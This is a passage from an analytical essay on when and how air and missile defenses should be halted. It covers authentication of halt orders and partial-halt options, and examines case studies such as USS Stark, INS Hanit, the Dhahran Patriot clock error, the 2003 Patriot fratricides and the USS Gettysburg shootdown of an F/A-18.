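In late 1943, Britain used false halt orders against German night fighters. SMU's *Operation Corona* describes how German-speaking refugees, many of them Jews who had escaped to Britain, posed on the radio as German ground controllers and told pilots to land immediately or patrol somewhere else. The German air force responded by using women as controllers, but this was a poor way to authenticate orders because the British then put German-speaking women on the air too.

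A modern enemy might try to halt a defense by forging an order, using decoys to make a crew doubt what it sees, or breaking into the network that carries orders and radar data. The easier a defense is to halt, the more an enemy gains by trying. Requiring two supervisors to agree helps if the enemy can deceive only one of them. It helps little if the enemy has corrupted the display they are both watching, and not at all if a forged order from headquarters overrules them both.

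Authentication, which means checking that an order came from its stated sender, guards against forgery. It doesn't protect against decoys, because the crew they confuse has the authority to halt. It may also fail against an intruder with stolen credentials, so it helps to confirm important orders over a separate channel.

Whether the check saves lives depends on how long it takes. A computer can verify a digital signature in a fraction of a second, so that check is almost always worth making. A spoken challenge and reply might take 10 seconds. Suppose genuine halt orders are always right, and waiting for the spoken check makes half of them too late to save the airliner in the earlier raid. Checking first then loses more lives than obeying at once unless over 60% of halt orders are forged. If the delay makes only one genuine order in ten too late, checking first is worthwhile when more than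 25% are forged.

It is usually better for the crew to stop firing at once, then check the halt order and resume if it is false. In the earlier example of a raid that allowed two shots at each missile, losing only the first shots led to about 11 deaths instead of 45. The supersonic missile left the ship's crew 16 seconds to decide, so a 10-second halt would still leave 6 seconds to fire. But an enemy could send one false order after another, so after the first forgery the crew should check each order before obeying it.

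This problem mostly concerns orders sent from a distance. An operator who halts the system from inside the control station has partly proved their identity by being there. An order that covers a whole region should have the strongest authentication, since one forged order could open the entire region to attack. An order to resume firing needs authentication too, because an enemy might forge one to make the battery shoot down a friendly aircraft.

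### Halts that stop less

Even on a factory machine, a stop does not have to cover the entire machine if that would cause hazards, according to the sensor manufacturer Leuze's summary of the rule. Halting an entire missile defense during a raid would clearly cause hazards.

The table compares partial halts in the example of ten missiles and a possible airliner, again with invented numbers. The covering battery can destroy 60% of the missiles, and one of the ten is aimed at the halted battery. The threshold is how likely a wrong shot must be before the halt, if it works, saves more lives than it loses.

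| Halt | Extra deaths if the system was right | Threshold | How the airliner could still be hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all firing | 45 | 23% | An interceptor is already in flight |
| Semi-automatic, time to approve three shots | 31.5 | 17% | The operator approves the wrong shot |
| Semi-automatic, time to approve all ten | 0 | Near zero | The operator approves the wrong shot |
| Halt only against aircraft | 0 | Near zero | The system has labeled it a missile |
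| Halt one battery while another covers | 15 | 9% | The second battery makes the same mistake |
| Leave only self-protection running | 40.5 | 21% | The system thinks it is attacking the battery |

Dropping to semi-automatic mode barely weakens the defense when missiles arrive slowly enough for a person to approve every shot, but it removes most of the defense against a fast raid. A system that drops to this mode resembles what Instrumentation Tools' *Safety-critical systems* calls a fail-soft system, which keeps running with reduced efficiency after a failure.

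A halt that applies only to aircraft does not weaken the defense against this raid because all ten weapons are missiles. The defense would be weaker if the enemy also sent bombers.

The U.S. Army already has an order that could be used to have a second battery ready when one is halted. "Cover" tells a unit to track a target and report that it is ready to fire, even if another unit is already engaging it. Headquarters could give that order to the second battery before halting the first. This isn't always possible, because the second battery needs the right kind of interceptors and a position from which it can reach the missiles. It also needs some independence from the first battery. In its 2020 manual, the Army described a network then in development, called IBCS, that would connect all of its air defense radars and launchers. Such a network makes it easier for one battery to cover for another,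 but it can also spread one radar's mistake to both.

Letting a system keep defending itself during a halt makes the most sense for a warship, where most of the people at risk are on board. It does little for a town, since the right of self-defense may not extend to defending others. It can also allow the kind of error a halt is meant to prevent. It would have allowed the 2003 Patriot shot at a British Tornado, which the system misclassified as an attack on itself.

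These partial halts remove much of the reason to make halting harder. If a mistaken halt would cause few deaths, a single person should be able to order it. In the raid example, holding fire on one doubtful track results in 4.5 deaths if the track was a real missile. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, letting any one of the three supervisors order that hold is better than waiting for two to agree.

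A total halt is still necessary when the fault affects the whole system, for example when the radar reports nonexistent missiles all over the sky. The crew can't hold tracks one at a time in that case. One solution is to let any one person stop all firing for a few seconds, but require a second person to extend the halt. With the three supervisors, about 3% of raids would suffer a needless pause, but only 0.03% would suffer a lasting false halt. The pause would also give the second supervisor time to look, which a vote before the halt would not.

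It is difficult to decide what should happen if nobody extends the halt. ISO requires a stopped machine to stay stopped until someone resets it, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The improvised Patriot halt of 2003 broke the second rule, because returning the launchers to ready could make the system fire at once. But a defense under attack can't safely stay off just because the second supervisor is busy. Returning to semi-automatic mode, in which the computer can't fire without the crew, is a reasonable compromise. During a raid too fast for people to approve each shot, someone would have to switch the system back to automatic mode.

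### If the system loses contact

A fail-safe rule would halt a weapon whenever it lost contact with its commanders. The idea generally makes sense for nuclear missiles. According to Instrumentation Tools, the United States rejected a system that would launch its nuclear weapons when communications failed, because the risk was too great. For an air defense, the same rule would let an enemy halt a battery by jamming its communications. US units that lose contact instead keep fighting under their last orders.

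Losing contact is also evidence of an attack. Suppose the ten-missile raid has a 1% chance of happening in any given hour. The battery loses contact in half the hours with a raid, because the enemy jams it, and in 2% of the others, because of ordinary faults. When contact is lost, the chance of a raid rises from 1% to about 20%. Before anything appears on radar, the threshold for halting the battery to protect a possible airliner therefore rises from 0.3% to nearly 6%. That supports keeping the battery ready to fire, but it is still far below the 23% that applies once the raid is certain, so the crew should be quicker to halt than it would be during a raid.

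Orders become less reliable as they age. A crew that lost contact under "weapons free" may not know that friendly aircraft are now returning by a different route, and one that lost contact under "weapons hold" may not know that an attack has begun. Commanders could give each order an expiry time and say in advance what replaces it.

They could base the replacement on the last air raid warning. US forces use white when an attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable, and red when it is imminent or in progress, and they can set different colors for aircraft and missiles. A battery that lost contact under white could fall back to weapons hold, with permission to fire on a missile clearly headed for the town or the battery itself. One that lost contact under red could stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but require a person to approve any shot at an aircraft.

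Preventing a loss of contact is better still. The U.S. Army tells units to plan primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and warns that the backups must not depend on the primary one. Otherwise a single failure could disable them all, just as a faulty display could affect all three supervisors who share it.

The answer is different if a weapon loses contact with its own crew, because then nobody can halt it. A Patriot launcher receives its launch commands from the control station by cable or radio, so it doesn't fire if it is cut off. The battery loses that launcher's missiles but can still use its other launchers. A weapon with its own radar and computer could keep firing, but it would no longer be operator-supervised, so it should stop by default. A ship's crew might reasonably make an exception for a last-ditch gun such as Phalanx, but they should decide that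 before an attack and limit the exception to fast objects heading straight for the ship.

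## Cases in which defenses were held back or switched off

If making defenses easy to halt is dangerous, we should find attacks that succeeded because somebody had halted the defense. But a defense can also be idle because nobody switched it on, its radar missed the incoming weapon, or its crew took too long to decide. These causes may explain a few well-known disasters that look at first like halted defenses. Making defenses harder to halt would help only against deliberate halts and perhaps against default settings that leave a weapon idle.

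### USS Stark: a gun that stayed in standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released in redacted form.

Sharp found that Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby throughout the attack. Its operator had left for the toilet about 20 minutes before the first hit, without telling the tactical action officer. The weapons control post was also unstaffed, and when an ensign went to take it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair. A sailor armed the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar, only seconds before the first hit.

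| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar picks up the Mirage |
| 21:03 | With the Mirage 80 km away, a sailor asks to send it a radio warning, and the tactical action officer says to wait |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship, 60 km away, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
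| 21:08 | The Mirage fires its second missile; Stark sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

Nobody had ordered the crew to hold fire. The rules of engagement gave the captain both the right and the responsibility to defend the ship, and included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The crew also had more time than in many missile attacks, with 11 minutes after the radar contact and four after the Mirage turned toward them. A powered-up Phalanx can fire within about five seconds. Even a halt that can be lifted in seconds can leave a ship undefended if nobody remembers to lift it.

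The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account three days after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he told reporters that the crew had been switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. He said the gun was normally in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Sharp's team formally questioned the participants and found that the gun never left standby, so its version of that night is more reliable. But Brindel's explanation is decent evidence that, to protect aircraft, the ship usually kept the gun from firing by itself.

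The failure on the Stark therefore came from a default setting and a slow decision. Requiring two people to agree to a halt would have changed nothing, because nobody ordered one. A rule that the gun must be in automatic in those waters unless the captain decided otherwise might have helped. The captain and his officers would still have needed to know the ship's level of readiness, and that night he believed it was higher than they did.

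Such flights had often passed without trouble, which helps explain the officers' calm. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis of the official inquiries, says that Iraq had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraqi aircraft flew over US ships every day. Still, the Navy had repeatedly warned Stark that an Iraqi pilot might attack the wrong ship, and Brindel had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack flights the day before.

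It is hard to say how much difference an active gun would have made. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned broadside to them. Without the turn, the missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone. The gun also had a badly connected wire that sometimes made it fail a test, and the crew had not test-fired it since 22 March. Brindel did not report the fault, partly because he had been told the gun worked in its "Battle Short" mode.

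Suppose the gun had a 50% chance of stopping each missile. If those chances were independent, it would have had a 25% chance of stopping both and a 75% chance of stopping at least one. But a blind zone or a faulty wire would have affected both shots, so stopping both or neither was more likely. Stopping only one might not have saved many people. The first missile failed to explode, but it carried burning propellant deep into the ship, and Sharp judged that it did more damage than the second. The Naval Institute's analysis, however, attributes the casualties to the second.

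Simpler measures might have protected Stark as effectively as the gun. Three days before the attack on Stark, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship. Stark sent its first radio warning only after the first missile was in the air. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the pilot who approached Coontz may never have meant to turn toward it.

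On Stark, the main operator of the equipment that detects enemy radar had deliberately turned off the sound that warns of an incoming missile. He later said that it went off too easily and distracted him. Cazares described the same problem with false alarms, and making Phalanx harder to halt would not have fixed it.

### INS Hanit: a halt the commander did not know about

The Israeli corvette INS Hanit is the clearest case of a deliberate halt. On 14 July 2006, during its war with Israel, Hezbollah fired two missiles from the Lebanese shore while the ship was about ten miles off the coast. One hit Hanit and killed four sailors. The other hit a merchant ship with an Egyptian crew about 35 miles out, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006).

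Hanit was well equipped to defend against such an attack. It carried 64 Barak missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles at short range, as well as a Phalanx gun, decoys and jamming equipment, but none of these stopped the missile.

Israeli newspapers published two explanations. Shortly after the attack, Greenberg's *Inquiry* reported the navy's initial finding that the interception system was off because Israeli aircraft were operating in the area, and that the navy had not known of any missile threat there. Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* describes a later inquiry, which found that one of the ship's officers had switched off some of the defenses about an hour before the hit without telling the commander. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, citing Defense News, identifies him as the electronic warfare officer and says he put the systems in standby.

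Both explanations could be true. An officer who believed Hezbollah had no anti-ship missiles and knew Israeli jets were overhead had a good reason to put the defenses in standby. By the threshold calculation, even a very small risk to the jets would justify it. Suppose a missile hit kills four people, the defenses stop nine missiles in ten, and the aircraft at risk carries two people. If the chance of a missile attack during the halt is 0.1%, the officer should halt whenever the chance of hitting a friendly jet is above about 0.2%. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the threshold rises to 15%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the main mistake was underestimating the threat.

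The committee that investigated the attack similarly found, as quoted in Defense Daily's *Committee*, that past information could have led the navy to assume that the enemy might have such weapons, and that it would have been advisable to operate accordingly. The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* likewise says that the navy had deactivated Barak because it did not know that Hezbollah had such advanced missiles.

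This weakens the argument for requiring a second person to approve a halt. The obvious second person was the ship's commander, but he belonged to the same navy and had presumably received the same intelligence, so his judgment was not independent enough to make a second approval valuable. The commander might well have agreed if the officer had asked.

Telling the commander that the defenses were off would still have been worthwhile, because he could have switched them back on if anything changed. From ten miles away, at about 300 m/s, the missile took roughly a minute to arrive. The crew could perhaps have restored the defenses from standby in that time, but the commander had no reason to try because he thought they were already on.

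Hanit would probably have had a good chance of stopping the missile if its defenses had been on. Industry and defense sources told Defense Daily that any of the ship's four layers of defense could have stopped it if that layer had been on and working. The Washington Examiner repeats a claim that Barak had demonstrated an interception rate above 95%. People who build or buy a weapon have an interest in blaming the crew, and missiles usually do better in tests than in combat. But even at half the claimed rate, Barak alone would have given the ship nearly an even chance.

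### Tower 22: nothing on the base could shoot

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Associated Press's *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan* (2024) reported the next day that troops there may have let the drone through by mistake because an American drone was returning at the same time. If so, the defense was held back to protect a friendly aircraft.

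The Army's investigation does not support that version. According to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a heavily redacted copy, an unknown object appeared on radar about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it landed. The investigators blamed the crew for failing to assess the unknown object, not for deciding that it was friendly. Troops on watch said they had seen two objects and taken them for birds or something too far away to matter.

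The returning drone therefore mattered as a distraction, and the militants may even have timed the attack to coincide with its landing. In February 2024, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford gave an intermediate account in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, reporting that the attacking drone probably flew too low to be detected. The later finding that radar had picked it up means the failure was more in assessing the drone than in detecting it.

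The crew at Tower 22 had few defenses they could have halted, because the base had no weapon designed to shoot down drones, only electronic systems meant to disable them or push them off course. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had refused a request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. It also refused a request for a better radar. An airman who had served at the base told The Intercept (2024) that the radar there was broken 80% of the time.

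Even without a weapon, the crew could have sounded an alarm. A propeller-driven drone flying at about 50 m/s takes four minutes to cover 12 km, long enough for many people to reach a bunker, though some would have been slow because most of the base was asleep. An enlisted leader ran the night shift, a role the investigators thought an officer should fill, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions." The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight and assigned more leaders to the base.

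Tower 22 was not equipped to shoot drones down, but its case suggests a lesson for bases that are. If the only friendly aircraft nearby is unmanned, a wrong shot usually kills nobody, so the threshold for halting is close to 100%. The crew should accept the loss of its own drone rather than risk letting an enemy one through. This wouldn't apply if a helicopter were landing.

### The 2026 war with Iran

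The deadliest attack on US troops in the 2026 war with Iran also happened without anyone halting the defenses. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait where the Army had recently moved some of its troops. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that radar and other defenses did not detect the drone, no alarm sounded, and investigators assigned no blame. Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes an Army review that defends the precautions taken before the attack.

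In a letter to the US commander in the region, Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026) cites press interviews in which soldiers said their own unit had judged the port unsuitable before the move because it lacked defenses. She also cites a report that the command had too few counter-drone systems to send one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that no request for defenses had been denied. The dispute is about whether the port had enough sensors and weapons, and making defenses harder to halt would not have supplied more.

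Low, slow drones will probably produce more cases like this. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), a study of the American defense of Israel, explains that such drones stay below the radar horizon until they are very close. If a crew hasn't seen a drone, its failure to engage isn't a wrongful halt.

Missiles that get through in a long war such as Ukraine's are harder to classify. From outside, a battery holding fire for a friendly aircraft looks the same as one that has run out of interceptors, and a government at war has good reasons not to say which is true. A report that a missile got through is therefore weak evidence about halts unless it also gives the state of the battery and its orders.

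### Dhahran: a battery that ran for too long

A Patriot air defense battery that failed during the Gulf War would have worked better if its crew had switched it off more often. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery was defending the nearby air base, but it never fired at the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

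Patriot's computer counted time in ticks of a tenth of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary can't represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimals can't represent one-third exactly. Patriot's 24-bit registers cut the number short, which made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too small. After 100 hours the computer had counted 3.6 million ticks, so its time was wrong by about a third of a second.

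When the radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where it should be next and searches only a small zone around that point, called the range gate. Because a Scud travels very fast, an error in the system's time moves the gate away from the missile. If the missile isn't inside the gate, the system discards the radar return and doesn't track or engage the missile.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) | Shift as a share of the gate |
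|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns are from GAO. The last follows from Israeli measurements, which found a shift of 20% after eight hours. If that shift was 55 m, the gate is about 275 m wide. Patriot loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, because the missile is then at the edge of the gate, and since the error grows steadily, this happens after about 20 hours. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 m/s) it gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 m, which would still put the missile far outside the gate.

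Restarting the system reset its clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. If the crew had restarted it every eight hours, the battery would have been down 12 times in the 100 hours, for at most 18 minutes in total. Instead, it was left running and was probably unable to track a Scud for the last 80 hours.

Nobody had told the crew how often it needed to restart, so it would be unfair to say that it refused to. The Army had received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack but assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. It had released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

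The Army knew so little about Patriot's performance partly because US commanders chose not to attach portable recorders that could have measured it, which they feared might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used recorders on their own Patriots and found the fault. The US commanders did accept some interruptions, since the Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict and each change took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

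Given Patriot's disputed record in that war, a working clock would have given the soldiers in the barracks a chance, not a guarantee.

Dhahran is a good reason to exempt maintenance from any rule that makes defenses harder to halt. A crew that needs a general's permission to switch off for 90 seconds will do it less often. Crews can restart a battery at a quiet moment and ask a neighboring battery to cover for it. Six batteries were protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so they could have taken turns restarting where their areas overlapped. The Stark's crew had a related problem with their gun, which they wrongly thought they could test-fire only in an area approved for gunnery.

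### What a list of disasters can support

Of the five attacks, only the one on Hanit clearly involved a deliberate halt.

| Attack | Why the defense did not fire | Opportunity to correct it | Would a harder halt have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Default setting and slow decision | 11 minutes after radar contact | Only if the rule also covered default settings |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error after continuous running | About 80 hours | No; it could have discouraged a restart |
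| INS Hanit, 2006 | Halt by one officer | About an hour | Perhaps, if the commander had objected |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Failure to assess a radar contact; no weapon to shoot it down | Four minutes to sound an alarm | No |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Failure to detect | None after the drone's approach began | No |

On both Stark and Hanit, the defenses had been idle long enough to fix the problem, but the people who could have fixed it did not know about it or did not think it mattered. Lack of time, the strongest argument for the inversion claim, was therefore not the cause in either case. A display that shows the captain which weapons are in standby, or a halt that expires unless someone renews it, would address these failures more directly than a second vote, and neither would slow down an officer who needs to stop a wrong shot.

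These cases can't show how often halts do harm, because they are famous for ending badly. Navies do not usually hold an inquiry when a gun is in standby and no attack comes, or when standby saves a helicopter that flew too close. To judge whether standby is dangerous, one would need to know how common it is. Suppose warships in a tense region keep their guns out of automatic 90% of the time. Then even if automatic mode gave no protection, there would be an 81% chance that two ships picked at random from those hit both had their guns out of automatic, so it would not be surprising to find Stark and Hanit in that state.

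Even without statistics, there are good engineering reasons to think that an active gun stops more missiles than an idle one. It is harder to tell whether an active gun saves more people than it endangers. To find out, a navy would have to count the friendly aircraft that came within range as well as the missiles. Attacks on warships are so rare that even a complete record might not answer the question.

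## Cases in which defenses fired at the wrong target

A navy that counted the friendly aircraft passing near its guns would also have to count the ones its guns hit. Each hit is a case in which the gun should have been halted and wasn't, and these cases are the main evidence against making defenses harder to stop. They don't prove that halting was too hard, because the crew may have had a working stop button and seen no reason to press it, or someone elsewhere may have noticed the mistake and had no quick way to tell the crew. Making a halt easier helps only if someone doubts the target in time and the existing halt procedure hinders them from stopping the gun.

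### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, and a US fighter fired at a Patriot. All three accidents happened within 11 days.

On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the battery appeared to be the target. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no answer. The crew fired, killing both men aboard the jet. Hawley notes that the rules permitted the shot as self-defense.

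Britain's Ministry of Defence held its own inquiry, which reported in 2004. It agreed that the crew had followed the rules but criticized the rules. The computer's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the battery had only an indirect link to headquarters. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

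The British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, far longer than the 10 seconds Hawley gives. Perhaps the inquiry counted from when the track appeared, and Hawley from when the computer classified it. If the crew had a minute, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry expected the computer to reclassify the jet as its flight path changed. The crew could have overridden the engagement with one button, but they did not want to because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

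The next day, a US F-16 pilot got a warning that a radar had locked on to the jet, and fired an anti-radiation missile at the source, which was a Patriot battery's radar. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The pilot had halted a defense, and the battery's crew had no control over this. Whoever the battery was protecting had to do without it until the Army replaced the radar. A count of people killed by wrong shots leaves out this loss of protection, which becomes more likely if pilots learn to fear their own side's defenses.

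According to Hawley's 2017 account, commanders began keeping launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. His earlier article in Armed Forces Journal instead describes standby as standard practice in some units after both shootdowns. The practice may have begun after the Tornado and spread later. In any case, some launchers must have been on standby before the next shootdown, because it began with an order to make them ready. The effect of such an order depends on the battery's mode:

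| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing can launch | The crew must approve each shot |
| Automatic | Nothing can launch | The system fires at any target that qualifies |

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

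The standby order probably didn't cause this death. If the launchers had been ready all along, the system would have fired at the false track as soon as the track qualified as a target, with no officer involved. Standby gave the battalion some time, which it could have used to ask whether any other sensor had seen a missile launch, but nobody had to decide to fire when that time ended. Semi-automatic mode would have required that decision, but it would also have slowed shots at real missiles.

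Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were wrong, but the error rate differed greatly by type of target. One of its ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles was wrong, as was its only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile. There was good reason to expect the latter error, because anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft and Iraq's air force did not fly during the war. On the fourth day, though, nobody could be sure that it would stay on the ground.

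The thresholds for halting also differ. In the earlier example of one missile heading for a town, a crew that might hit a single-seat jet should keep firing unless the chance of a mistake is above 82%, which is far higher than a 10% error rate. If the threat is instead an anti-radiation missile that would kill two people in the battery, and the interceptor stops nine in ten, a crew that might hit a two-seat Tornado should hold fire when the chance of a mistake is above 47%. The true chance in the Tornado case was probably much higher.

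A single case can't establish an error rate, but this one suggests that armed forces should check how well a system recognizes threats to itself before exempting self-defense from every halt.

Part of the problem comes from the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets, and a single missile that got through could have destroyed a city. Almost no amount of doubt would have justified halting Safeguard. Patriot works much lower, among fighters and airliners, where the claim that defenses should be harder to halt than offensive weapons is much less plausible.

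The Army had some warning of this. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews first used the automatic mode in combat. After 2003, the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching operators how to question the computer's classifications. These changes should make crews more likely to halt when they need to, because the crew that fired on the Tornado had a way to stop but saw no reason to use it.

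The failures to halt mistaken firings in 2003 led the Air Force to impose a much broader halt, barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission. If an armed force makes small, selective halts difficult in order to keep its defenses running, its commanders may switch everything off after the first accident.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after US strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni group that had been firing missiles and drones at ships. Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defense, which included protecting these jets. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

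The crew should have had several ways to recognize the jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how they failed:

- The Identification Friend or Foe equipment, which asks an aircraft for a coded reply, had failed repeatedly during the deployment. It was not working properly that night, and the sailors on watch didn't know.
- Link 16, the data link through which friendly forces share positions, had become unreliable. It went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times, though it was back before the shots.
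- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which required the crew to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots.
- The radar aircraft flying overhead had problems with its own radar.

Having all these problems on one night is less surprising if each source is often unreliable. If four sources each fail independently on 30% of nights, all four will fail on about one night in 120, so a ship that spends months in combat can expect to have such a night.

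The crew also lacked the plan that would have helped them interpret the display. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning the strikes, and sailors on watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a group exercise before the deployment from ten days to two.

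The Houthis then responded sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships. Air Force Times reports that the reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to raise concerns. The watch changed while the jets were on their way back. People on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so when two more appeared as "unknown," they mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

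The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, but then lists faults that are hard to reconcile with that claim. Navy officials told reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing defects in Aegis.

Still, the computer did not fire by itself. The Navy's investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent." Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology.

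#### Five minutes without an order

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. The investigators expected them to give "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. They also concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

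According to Air Force Times, the lawyer on the admiral's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Some people called for a cease-fire, but TWZ reports that others ignored the calls or did not hear them. The battle watch captain, who runs the watch for a strike group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

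Most of the delay came too late to affect either shot. The first report reached the staff at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, and Gettysburg had fired both missiles by 11:26. An order to prevent the second launch would have had to reach the ship's crew within about a minute. By the time of the first report, only an in-flight abort or a miss could have saved the first jet, though its crew could still eject. The remaining minutes mattered mainly for a third Super Hornet, which the ship's crew tracked but did not fire at. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, and it remains unclear what saved that jet.

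Even a strict standard of proof for holding fire would not have excused the second shot. Suppose a cruise missile that got through would kill 20 sailors, and the interceptor had a 70% chance of stopping it. The crew should then hold fire to protect a two-person jet only if the chance of a mistake is above 88%. Suppose the crew first put that chance at 20%, and were 50 times as likely to hear "Stop shooting at us" if they were firing at a friendly jet as if they were firing at a missile. Hearing it should have raised their estimate to 93%, which is above the threshold.

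The strength of the inversion claim therefore depends on what makes the halt harder. A crew that required strong evidence before halting could still have stopped in time to protect the second jet, because the radio call was strong evidence. Requiring two officers to agree would only have added an obstacle, since no officer with the authority to order a halt did so that night.

Saving the first jet would have required a halt before anyone fired. For example, once the identification equipment became unreliable, a standing order could have required the ship to check with the carrier before firing at anything on the jets' route home. But an enemy missile might come in along the same route, and the check would then leave the crew less time to respond. The watch would also have needed to know about the fault to follow the order.

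#### What happened to the second missile

Accounts differ on whether anyone aborted the missile that Gettysburg fired at the second jet. Within days of the shootdown, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. A year later, The Washington Times wrote that the missile had "deactivated before impact."

The jet's crew gave investigators a different account. They said they saw the missile's rocket motor burn out, but the missile kept coming and passed one or two plane lengths behind them. They felt the jet shake and then watched the missile explode in the water. The pilot had turned on the afterburners to outrun it, and the crew had come close to ejecting.

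The motor burning out doesn't mean that anyone aborted the missile, because this type normally uses up its fuel and coasts the rest of the way. If the crew saw it reach the water, the cruiser can't have destroyed it in midair. In that case, the missile either simply missed or lost guidance, and the loss of guidance could have been deliberate or accidental. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) calls the event a "near miss" and mentions no abort.

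The missile therefore probably missed. If the jet had been a little slower, the aviators might have had to eject to survive. The crew could have deliberately stopped guiding the missile, but the phrase in The Washington Times is weak evidence of that, and the case doesn't show that a crew in combat can reliably abort an interceptor.

### Two airliners

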